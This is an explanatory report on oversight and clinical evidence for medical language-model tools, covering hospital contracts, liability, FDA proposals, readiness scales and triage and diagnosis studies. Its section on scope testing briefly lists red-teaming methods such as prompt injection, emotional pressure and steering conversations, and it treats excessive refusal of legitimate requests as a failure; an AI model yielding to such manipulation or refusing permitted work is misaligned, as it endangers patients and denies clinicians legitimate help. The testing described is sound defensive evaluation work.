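When no device rule applies, the purchase contract is often the first control. A hospital can ask for error rates on patients like its own, notice before the supplier changes the model, and compensation if the product causes harm. It can also insist on keeping patient data within its own systems. Stanford's health system routes every request to a language model through its own gateway, which logs the traffic, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). Stanford plans to connect suppliers' tools to the same platform. A small hospital has less bargaining power and may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

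When a hospital builds or adapts its own tool, many decisions fall to an internal committee. Unlike a device regulator, the committee can consider how staff will use the tool on a particular ward, but it is judging its own institution's project. Stanford estimated ChatEHR's first-year savings at $6 million, assuming for the chat tool that each query saved ten minutes. A hospital that expects such savings has a reason to accept a fairly high error rate, and it doesn't need an outside body's approval to do so.

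Accreditation could put some outside pressure on hospitals. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. They advise hospitals to set up formal oversight, inform patients, protect data, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary and does not set a maximum error rate for any task.

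Malpractice law applies whether or not a tool is a medical device. A US patient generally has to show that the care fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this caused an injury. That can be difficult if the doctor relied on a summary that nobody kept or that was missing a line. Lawsuits also come after the harm, although the prospect of one may persuade a hospital to test more carefully. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, possibly including a hospital, can be liable as its manufacturer.

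None of these controls works well when staff use personal accounts. If a doctor pastes a patient's history into a consumer chatbot at home, the hospital has no log of the request and may have no contract that protects the data. The practice is probably common, since many physicians use consumer AI tools at work. A ban is hard to enforce, so many hospitals offer an approved alternative. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 survey at several institutions in which physicians considered approved access necessary, and 94 per cent thought safe clinical use required training. Stanford has not published evidence on whether ChatEHR reduced the use of personal accounts.

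### The dispute over who should answer for failures

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its August 2026 discussion paper about generative AI devices, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya reported that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reported that the telehealth group ATA Action also called for manufacturer accountability.

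The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, had already made a similar request in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). It asked for standards that suppliers would have to meet after a tool enters use. MedTech Dive reported that hospitals and medical groups regarded monitoring tools in use as the manufacturer's job, and that many hospitals lacked the resources to do it.

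The providers have a good argument that the developer knows more about the model than any one hospital does. The developer knows how it trained the model, can test it once for thousands of customers, and can correct a fault for all of them. A hospital sees only its own patients and may not learn that another hospital has already found the same error.

Industry groups want rules that depend more on how a device is used. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include model developers and health systems, told the FDA to evaluate a device on specific tasks under its intended conditions of use. It also argued that risk depends partly on how urgent the situation is and whether a qualified person reviews the output. On this view, a developer could hardly be expected to vouch for a model's emergency rankings if it never offered the model for that purpose.

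The technology association CTA acknowledged that few established protocols specify who should monitor generative tools after hospitals start using them. It asked for guidance and partnerships between the FDA, developers and health organisations, but opposed burdensome mandates. After an FDA meeting in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed had argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market, as RAPS reported.

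ChatEHR shows why neither the developer nor the hospital can take all the responsibility. If a summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy, the model may have overlooked it, which is the developer's fault. But Stanford's software may have lost it while splitting a long record, or the clinician may have selected only the past year of notes, and the developer has no control over either.

Unell and colleagues predicted more accurately whether a user would reject an answer when they considered the user's department, the user's profession and the model, as well as the question. Rejection is not the same as error, but the result suggests that a developer's tests in one hospital may not show how useful the tool will be in another.

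It would be reasonable to hold developers responsible for the model's general behaviour and any medical use they promote, and hospitals responsible for the instructions, data connections and workflows they add. Small hospitals would still have work they cannot do. Many could afford the model fees for ChatEHR's chat tool, about 1,500 dollars a month, but the staff cost much more. Shah and colleagues thank 110 contributors in addition to the paper's many authors.

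The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to address the lack of infrastructure and resources and to focus oversight after deployment on higher-risk devices, according to 24x7, a trade magazine on medical equipment. Larger hospitals could share their tests or even their tools. A shared test would still need local checks, because another hospital's records and instructions will differ. In the EU, sharing a tool with a separate legal entity would end the in-house exemption, so the hospital best able to test a model could not simply give it to a smaller hospital.

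The American Hospital Association also urged the FDA in August 2026 not to create barriers to clinical decision support (*AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input*, 2026). This request makes developer accountability harder to achieve, because the FDA cannot impose a device manufacturer's duties on the developer of a tool covered by the decision-support exemption. The hospital would then have to obtain test results and promises of support through its contract, where small hospitals have the least leverage.

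## What clinical studies show about readiness

A hospital that cannot test a language model itself has to rely on published studies. These studies cover different models, patients and purposes, and a good result for one purpose may not carry over to another. Readiness scales help hospitals compare the studies because each level requires a particular kind of evidence.

### Three readiness scales

The US Department of Defense uses the general nine-level scale that NASA developed. From level 4 upwards, the level depends mainly on how complete the technology is and how closely the test setting resembles real use.

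The US military also has a biomedical version of the readiness scale, which ties the later levels to clinical trials and FDA decisions. Roughly, a device in its final design is in trials at level 7 and reaches level 8 when the FDA approves or clears it. At level 9, it is on sale and its maker monitors it. The level therefore depends on the legal route as well as the evidence. UpDoc would be at level 8 because it has 510(k) clearance, although its application included no clinical testing. Software that Congress has excluded from device law could not reach level 8 on this scale, even after several successful trials.

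*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the general scale for software that learns from data. The adapted scale starts at level 0, with an idea and some mathematics. Tests on public benchmark datasets belong to level 2. Level 4 requires real data from the intended application, because differences between tidy research data and messy real data tend to appear at this stage. At level 6, developers build product-quality software for specific uses. If users need explanations, developers must also test whether the explanations faithfully reflect the model's decisions. The later levels cover deployment and monitoring.

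The table below applies the upper levels of the general scale to the imaginary hospital's list of possible diagnoses. The last column is one reasonable interpretation, since no official one exists for language models.

| Level | General scale | Evidence for a list of possible diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components validated in a laboratory | Correct answers to exam questions and written cases |
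| 5 | Components validated in a relevant environment | Correct answers from the records of past patients |
| 6 | Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | The intended users get good results on simulated cases |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in an operational environment | Supervised use with real patients |
| 8 | Finished system qualified through tests | A successful trial in routine care |
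| 9 | System proven in operation | Good results over a long period of routine use |

### One model at several levels

All three scales assume that a technology is being developed for a known use, so they fit a general-purpose model poorly. The hospital's model could be at level 9 as an office assistant, because millions of people already use it for letters and reports. It might reach level 7 for discharge letters after a supervised pilot on one ward. It would still be at level 4 for ranking emergency patients if it had been tested only on written cases.

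Before large language models existed, the National Academies' report on detecting biological attacks, *Technologies to Enable Autonomous Detection for BioWatch*, warned that a mature product may be less ready for a particular setting than a less mature one. A readiness level for a language model is therefore useful only if it names the task, the users and the setting.

Lavin and colleagues add the rule that a system is only as ready as its least mature part. In a hospital, the system includes the model, the hospital's own instructions and the software that fetches patients' records. If that software is an untested prototype, the whole system is a prototype, however well established the model is.

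### Members of the public with a chatbot

Language models have passed medical licensing examinations for several years. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether people at home could benefit from the models' medical knowledge. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024 and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered.

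The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would and mostly relied on internet search and their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The models named conditions very well when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly, but most of that advantage disappeared when people used the models.

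| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used chatbots. The models alone chose the correct next step in 56.3 per cent of cases on average. Participants using a model did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the control group.

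The table shows two separate losses. The first occurred because participants left out important facts. In one scenario, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. A sudden onset can indicate bleeding around the brain, so someone who mentions only a bad headache has left out the most important clue. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. Participants added further symptoms later in only seven of those.

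The second loss, at least as large for every model, occurred when the chatbot named a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct, so participants had to choose between them without medical training. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described a possible brain bleed in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

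### Why examination scores did not predict these results

An examination question contains the facts a doctor would need, usually in a sensible order and often with a list of possible answers. Its writer has already decided what to ask the patient and which details matter. A patient using a language model at home has to do that work, then interpret the reply and act on it. A high examination score is evidence of medical knowledge, but it doesn't measure any of those steps.

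Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, selected to cover the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60 per cent. But in several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions matched to a scenario, while fewer than 20 per cent of the participants who used it got that scenario right.

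Developers often try to make tests more realistic by having a second language model play the patient. The researchers ran 300 such conversations, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of them, far more often than real people did. Their performance on a scenario was unrelated to real people's performance on it. They were also unnaturally consistent, either always right or always wrong about what to do in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario.

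All three models are now old, and the percentages probably don't apply to their successors. A newer model might reduce the first loss by asking when the headache started, and the second by giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. Their participants were also imagining an illness from a written scenario, and a person in pain may describe symptoms better or worse than they did.

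### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, researchers in New York began testing its advice on how urgently people need care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the work the first independent safety evaluation of the product. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) lists the underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini that reasons before it answers.

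The main test used 30 scenarios, each in one version with measurements such as blood results and one without. The team sent each version 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, for a total of 960 answers. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

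In the result that made the news, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure is 33 of 64 answers, all about either an asthma attack that inhalers had only partly relieved or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma scenario accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Some of these answers recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences. According to Digital Health Insights, the chatbot sometimes described the danger correctly in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

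The researchers also tested four classic emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across all six emergencies, the under-triage rate would be 17 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real patients would get dangerous advice, because the researchers chose the scenarios and repeated each one many times with small changes. The results do suggest a specific weakness, because the chatbot handled unmistakable emergencies well but not the asthma attack that was still getting worse.

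Two other results received less attention. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 65 per cent of its answers about problems that patients could safely monitor at home. The rate was 95 per cent when the patient's message contained no measurements and 34 per cent when it included them. ChatGPT Health also performed erratically in suicide scenarios. For one person who had identified a method, it displayed its crisis message in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them, although such results have no obvious bearing on whether a suicidal person needs the message.

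An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the chatbot was designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context, rather than for a single response to a scenario. In the statement, reposted in Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, the company also said that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still improving the model's safety before a wider release.

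Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They couldn't use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In their first experiment, on their own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to pick a lettered option, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely. With the same change in format, GPT-5.2 went from 4 correct answers out of 25 to 25 out of 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

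The second experiment used the original test's own scenarios. With the original prompts, six models under-triaged the emergencies in 17 per cent of answers, all on one version of the asthma case. With patient-style messages and free-text answers, the rate rose to 50 per cent. All of these errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which fell into the 24 to 48 hour category under the scoring. Many free-text answers also asked the patient to check something first and go to hospital if the result was bad. Across all 60 cases, free-text answers were slightly less accurate than answers to the original prompts (78.7 against 81.8 per cent).

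OpenAI was therefore right that making a model answer with a single letter can misrepresent what it would tell a patient. But neither study included a real conversation, so the company's suggestion that follow-up questions would fix the problem is still untested. Bean and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt it, since their participants could ask as many questions as they liked. Format effects persisted in models newer than the one behind ChatGPT Health, so they may well affect tests of later models too.

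### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best evidence from routine care comes from Kenya. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's work during the visit. When the officer fills in a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the software sends GPT-4o the notes and a summary of relevant guidelines. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, or red for a serious problem the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

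An earlier version worked only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda also had to adjust the alerts, because red warnings about missing details of the patient's history at first appeared more often than staff could realistically have acted on.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool across 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. The research team came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, but independent physicians judged the visits from the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other clinicians' patients, a difference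 that could easily be due to chance.

Judging care from notes is a weakness of the AI Consult study because the tool also prompts clinicians to write better notes. A visit can look safer because the clinician recorded a question that colleagues ask but don't write down. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in two Nigerian clinics. Physicians saw the same patients as the health workers and judged the plans without knowing which ones a model had influenced. Laboratory tests provided a further check.

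A randomised trial of AI Consult followed. The health organisation PATH (2025) described it as Phase 3, the stage at which drug developers run large confirmatory trials. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

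Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favoured the tool. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

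The documented quality of care did improve. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. They found no serious harm caused by the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest effect on outcomes such as death or hospital admission would require more than 100,000 patients.

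Outcomes may have stayed the same despite better plans partly because clinicians often did not follow the model's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and considered 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases and partly in 57 per cent. The panel thought the clinician's decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 72 per cent. In these visits, clinicians neglected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, which is the opposite of the automation bias that regulators worry about.

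Other explanations are also plausible. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, and most of their patients would have recovered within two weeks anyway. Agweyu and colleagues describe the results as a benchmark for their time, since newer models will probably reason better. A better model might catch errors that GPT-4o did not flag, but it would not necessarily help with the ignored warnings, because most of those were already sound.

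### Diagnosis and triage in hospitals

The most prominent 2026 study of emergency diagnosis appeared in *Science* in April. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 76 patients from the hospital's emergency department. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reported that they did not clean up the records first. The model and two experienced doctors made diagnoses at three points, from arrival to admission, and physicians who did not know the source of each diagnosis compared them.

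o1's lead over the doctors was largest when patients arrived, when their records contained the least information. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* reports that at that stage o1 gave the right or a very close diagnosis in 67.1 per cent of cases, against 55.3 and 50 per cent for the two doctors. Among the 76 patients, that is 9 more cases than one doctor and 13 more than the other. For a separate set of written patient-management cases, epocrates reported a median score of 89 per cent for the model and 34 per cent for doctors using conventional resources.

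Other doctors had already treated these patients, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) explained. The two comparison doctors also worked from the records alone, so they could not notice that a patient was sweating or ask another question. Nobody acted on the model's answers, so the study could not show whether they would have helped or harmed anyone. In their abstract, quoted by MedicalBrief, the researchers described an urgent need for prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of care.

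Microsoft's MAI-DxO can order tests step by step. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reported in October that the system diagnosed more accurately than generalist physicians and chose cheaper tests. Microsoft's best earlier results came from pairing it with OpenAI's o3. The comparison with physicians was a simulation, in which test results arrive without delay and patients do not refuse scans.

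Diagnosing patients correctly on arrival is also a different task from deciding who should be seen first. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to the imaginary hospital's emergency ranking. They gave GPT-5-mini pairs of notes from 228,104 children's emergency visits and asked which child was more urgently ill. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and was more accurate when one child was much sicker than the other. This is somewhat reassuring, but a waiting room contains many pairs of patients, and a ranking that gets about a quarter of them wrong would often put someone in the wrong place.

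The strongest prospective evidence on diagnosis is a study of AMIE, a conversational research system from Google that uses the company's own language models. AMIE interviewed 98 real patients by text before urgent appointments at an academic primary care clinic and suggested possible diagnoses to them, whereas o1 had no contact with the emergency patients in the *Science* study. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found that AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, even though AMIE had no access to the patients' records.

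Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the safety rules agreed in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. With no safety stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of stops could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, which would be several patients a week in a busy clinic.

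In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers real triage the decisive test for chatbots that advise patients, and he thinks human clinicians still have the advantage there. Doctors learn to draw a diagnosis out of a patient's incomplete, disorganised story, the step that written cases omit.

### Where the studies fall on the scale

The levels below are judgements based on the general scale as applied to diagnosis earlier in this section. Each level applies only to the named model and purpose.

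| Study | Model | Level | Purpose the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | 4; failed the test for level 6 | None for members of the public judging their own symptoms |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health with GPT-5 mini | 4 | Recognising classic emergencies in written cases |
| Emergency study in *Science* | o1 | 5 | Second opinion on a diagnosis, from records |
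| Narang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 5 | Telling a much sicker child from a less sick one |
| AMIE study | Google's research system | 7 | Taking a history before an urgent clinic visit, with a physician watching |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2025 release | 7 to 8 | Helping clinical officers make better plans and notes |

AI Consult is hard to assign a readiness level because the finished tool worked in ordinary clinics, as level 8 requires, but did not achieve the trial's main aim. On the biomedical scale it would stay at level 7 because the FDA has not cleared it. ChatGPT Health could look like a level 9 product because people outside OpenAI already use it, but the published evidence on its triage advice consists of written cases.

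None of these studies used a model that was among the most capable in December 2026. Newer models will probably do better on tasks that depend on medical knowledge, including diagnosis from records. Results that depend on people's behavior, such as incomplete descriptions of symptoms and ignored warnings, are more likely to hold for newer models, but researchers would have to repeat the experiments to know.

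AI Consult's trial is the largest, but it is of limited help to the imaginary hospital because AI Consult reviews a decision that a clinician has already made, whereas the hospital's model would suggest diagnoses first. The *Science* study is closer to that task, but it did not include a doctor reading the model's list. Of the hospital's clinical tasks, ranking emergency patients has the weakest support, because the evidence is a study of children's past visits rather than of patients in an actual queue.

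The hospital could get better evidence without putting anyone at risk. For several months, nurses would order the queue as usual while the model ranked the same patients without showing the nurses its ranking. Researchers would then count how many of the patients who deteriorated had been ranked lower by the model than by the nurses. The FDA has proposed methods for clinically confirming a model's performance, but a hospital can run this comparison before any regulator asks for it.

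## The FDA's proposal to test models as clinicians are tested

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might test such products before sale. One idea is to assess them somewhat like doctors, who sit examinations, practise under observation and face further checks during their careers.

The paper has no legal force. The FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The FDA also leaves open whether it could carry out these ideas under existing law or would need new powers.

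Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that many companies had expected draft guidance and that formal policy could still be months or years away. The FDA's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019, and the key guidance came several years later. In the meantime, the FDA may set policy through its decisions about individual products. For example, the first change control plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them.

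### From medical licences to device tests

Device makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's concern that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. Similarly, no medical examination can cover every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a sample of knowledge and skills, and supervisors then watch the new doctor at work.

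Innolitics names three articles that the FDA cites for the comparison with clinicians: one by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026); one by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), which proposes a licensing framework; and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). As the FDA summarizes two recent studies, generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules to evaluate effectively. The studies propose a system modelled on medical training, licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

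The FDA's own version is more cautious. A medical licence lets a doctor treat almost any condition, but the FDA would still assess one product for its intended use. A true licence might suit a general-purpose model better because nobody would have to list every purpose in advance, though it would require much more trust in the examination.

There are good reasons to doubt that examinations can show whether a language model is ready for hospital use. A doctor who passes one has also spent years on wards and can usually get a coherent story out of a frightened patient. A language model can pass without that ability, and in the study by Bean and colleagues, examination scores poorly predicted the results. A fault in a model can also recur in every hospital that uses it, while a weak doctor harms only their own patients. On the other hand, a model can work through thousands of test cases overnight,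 which no trainee could do.

Utah has tried something closer to a licence. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Under the announced terms, the system could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system could work without that review.

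The doctors' review of the first cases resembles a trainee's period of supervision, but 250 cases is a small sample for detecting rare errors. Even if the doctors found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent. Although a state can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, it cannot waive federal device law.

### Two measures of risk

The FDA would scale the testing to each software function's risk, which it measures by how independently the function operates and the consequences of a wrong output.

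Software can have roughly four levels of independence. It can give information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event, without directing any action. It can also direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act entirely on its own. The consequences range from limited to severe. The table shows the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them.

| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
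|---|---|---|
| Advises on what to do | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the scheme to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The more independently software acts, the less chance anyone has to stop a wrong output before it hurts a patient. The IMDRF matrix also has two dimensions, but it was designed for software that supplies information and does not distinguish supervised from autonomous action.

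The FDA regards directiveness as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. This is a better test than the one British workshop participants suggested, which would treat "you may have this disease" as leaving the decision to the user. The FDA is also considering conversations that gradually turn into instructions, like the one about potassium and a heart failure patient's evening tablet.

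Several other factors could raise the risk. A patient may be less able than a doctor to spot a wrong answer, and a generalist less able than a specialist. Software that only reports a measurement can also be dangerous if nobody can check the number. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to presuming that software is riskier because patients use it, and contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The distinction is fair, but the FDA has only suggested that the risk could be higher when patients use the software.

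For tools that advise people where to seek care, the FDA would count both recommending too little care and recommending too much as errors. A tool that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies, but it would cause needless anxiety and crowd out other patients. ChatGPT Health made both kinds of error in the New York test.

The imaginary hospital's emergency ranking would score high on both measures, because staff normally follow it. The list of possible diagnoses is harder to place, because it goes beyond informing the doctor and comes close to directing them if it ranks one disease far above the rest and names the scan to order. The Chamber complains that the FDA has given no clear criteria for this boundary and asks for worked examples from different specialties.

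### The ten benchmarking elements

Testing would begin with benchmarking, which involves no patient care. The FDA describes benchmarks as well-defined, reusable tests and datasets that measure performance at a particular time. A manufacturer could also develop tests for its own device. The agency lists ten elements, and the device's intended use and risk would determine which apply.

| Group | Elements | Sample test |
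|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating; staying within scope; expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | How soon does the device advise emergency care as a simulated patient gets worse? |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculations and measurements; communication | Does it adjust a dose correctly for weight and kidney function? |
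| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility; performance in different groups of patients | Does the answer stay the same when testers reword the case or reorder the facts? |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and carrying out tasks with several steps | Does it stop for human approval before an action that nobody can reverse? |

The last group applies only to devices that plan and carry out such tasks. The others apply more widely, and some would reveal faults that ordinary examination questions miss. In the escalation test, for instance, a simulated patient might begin with a mild wheeze and be unable to finish a sentence by the sixth message. Testers would record when the device first advised emergency care and whether it had been too reassuring before that. ChatGPT Health, which had trouble with worsening asthma, could have failed this test.

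A robustness test might also have revealed its erratic crisis messages. The FDA would treat false confidence about disputed or outdated information as a safety failure under the element on uncertainty, so a device could lose marks for how it expressed an answer as well as for the answer itself.

Manufacturers would choose their methods and pass marks before testing. They would take their scoring criteria from clinical guidelines or have experts validate them, and the people applying the criteria would be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The FDA adds that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". A company whose device runs on an OpenAI model therefore probably could not use another OpenAI model to grade it. An independent judge could still be inaccurate, and the British sandbox concluded that an automated judge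 was not enough on its own.

The FDA is also considering synthetic data and virtual patients, which would make large tests cheaper. It asks how manufacturers should account for the differences between synthetic and real data. These differences can be large, as Bean and colleagues found with simulated patients.

### Why the FDA would test the finished product

The FDA would test the device as the manufacturer intends to deploy it, not just the model inside it. The law firm WSGR explains that the model's instructions, document retrieval, safety filters, workflow and screen design can all affect performance. Benchmark results for the model alone are therefore unlikely to show that a medical device built on it is competent.

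A test of the model alone would also miss errors in the surrounding software, for example if ChatEHR lost a page while splitting a long record. A well-designed device can also prevent some of its model's mistakes, as UpDoc's fixed dose calculator does. Two hospitals that build tools on the same model could therefore use the same test cases, but one tool's scores would not apply to the other.

### Scope as a measurable property

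Device makers usually describe a product's scope in its labelling. The FDA proposes to test whether a generative device actually stays within it. Testers would try to push the device outside its purpose by:

- asking directly for something it should not do
- hiding instructions in a document it reads, a technique called prompt injection
- applying emotional pressure
- steering a long conversation away from the original subject

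A device that refuses legitimate requests would also fail. Without that condition, a manufacturer could get a perfect score for scope by making its product refuse everything.

Suppose a company sells a tool for adjusting insulin and tests it with 200 requests within its purpose and 200 outside it. If the tool wrongly answers 10 of the requests outside its purpose and wrongly refuses 30 of those within it, it exceeds its scope 5 per cent of the time and refuses excessively 15 per cent of the time. Tightening the filter might reduce the rate of exceeding scope to 1 per cent but raise the rate of excessive refusal to 25 per cent. The company would have to decide which balance is safer for patients and defend that decision.

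Weissman and colleagues ran a similar test, but the only control on the model was examples in the prompt. A finished device could have several more controls, and scope tests would show how well they work together.

These tests require a declared scope. The FDA's test could show that a tool intended for insulin also gives cancer advice. But if a supplier sells a general assistant for "office and professional work" and denies any medical purpose, testers have no medical boundary to check, and the test could not determine which medical questions the assistant should answer.

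### Five methods of clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not predict how a device performs in use. It would therefore ask for some confirmation in real or realistic conditions, though it "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". Its five methods could be applied to the emergency ranking as follows, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure.

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The model ranks patients from past records, and researchers compare its order with what happened to them. Synthetic cases can fill gaps in the data.
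2. **Shadow deployment.** The model ranks patients who are in the waiting room now, but staff do not see the result.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors present with rehearsed symptoms, nurses write notes, and the model ranks the actors.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Qualified clinicians review the model's rankings of real patients, sometimes without knowing which rankings came from the model.
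5. **Prospective study.** Nurses use the ranking in practice while researchers follow the patients. This could be a randomised trial.

Shadow deployment uses live data without affecting care, but it cannot show whether a nurse would have followed the model's advice or corrected it.

In the Nairobi trial of AI Consult, a shadow deployment would have recorded the good advice but would not have shown that clinicians ignored much of it. If a tool relies on clinicians to act on its output, at least one test should include clinicians using it.

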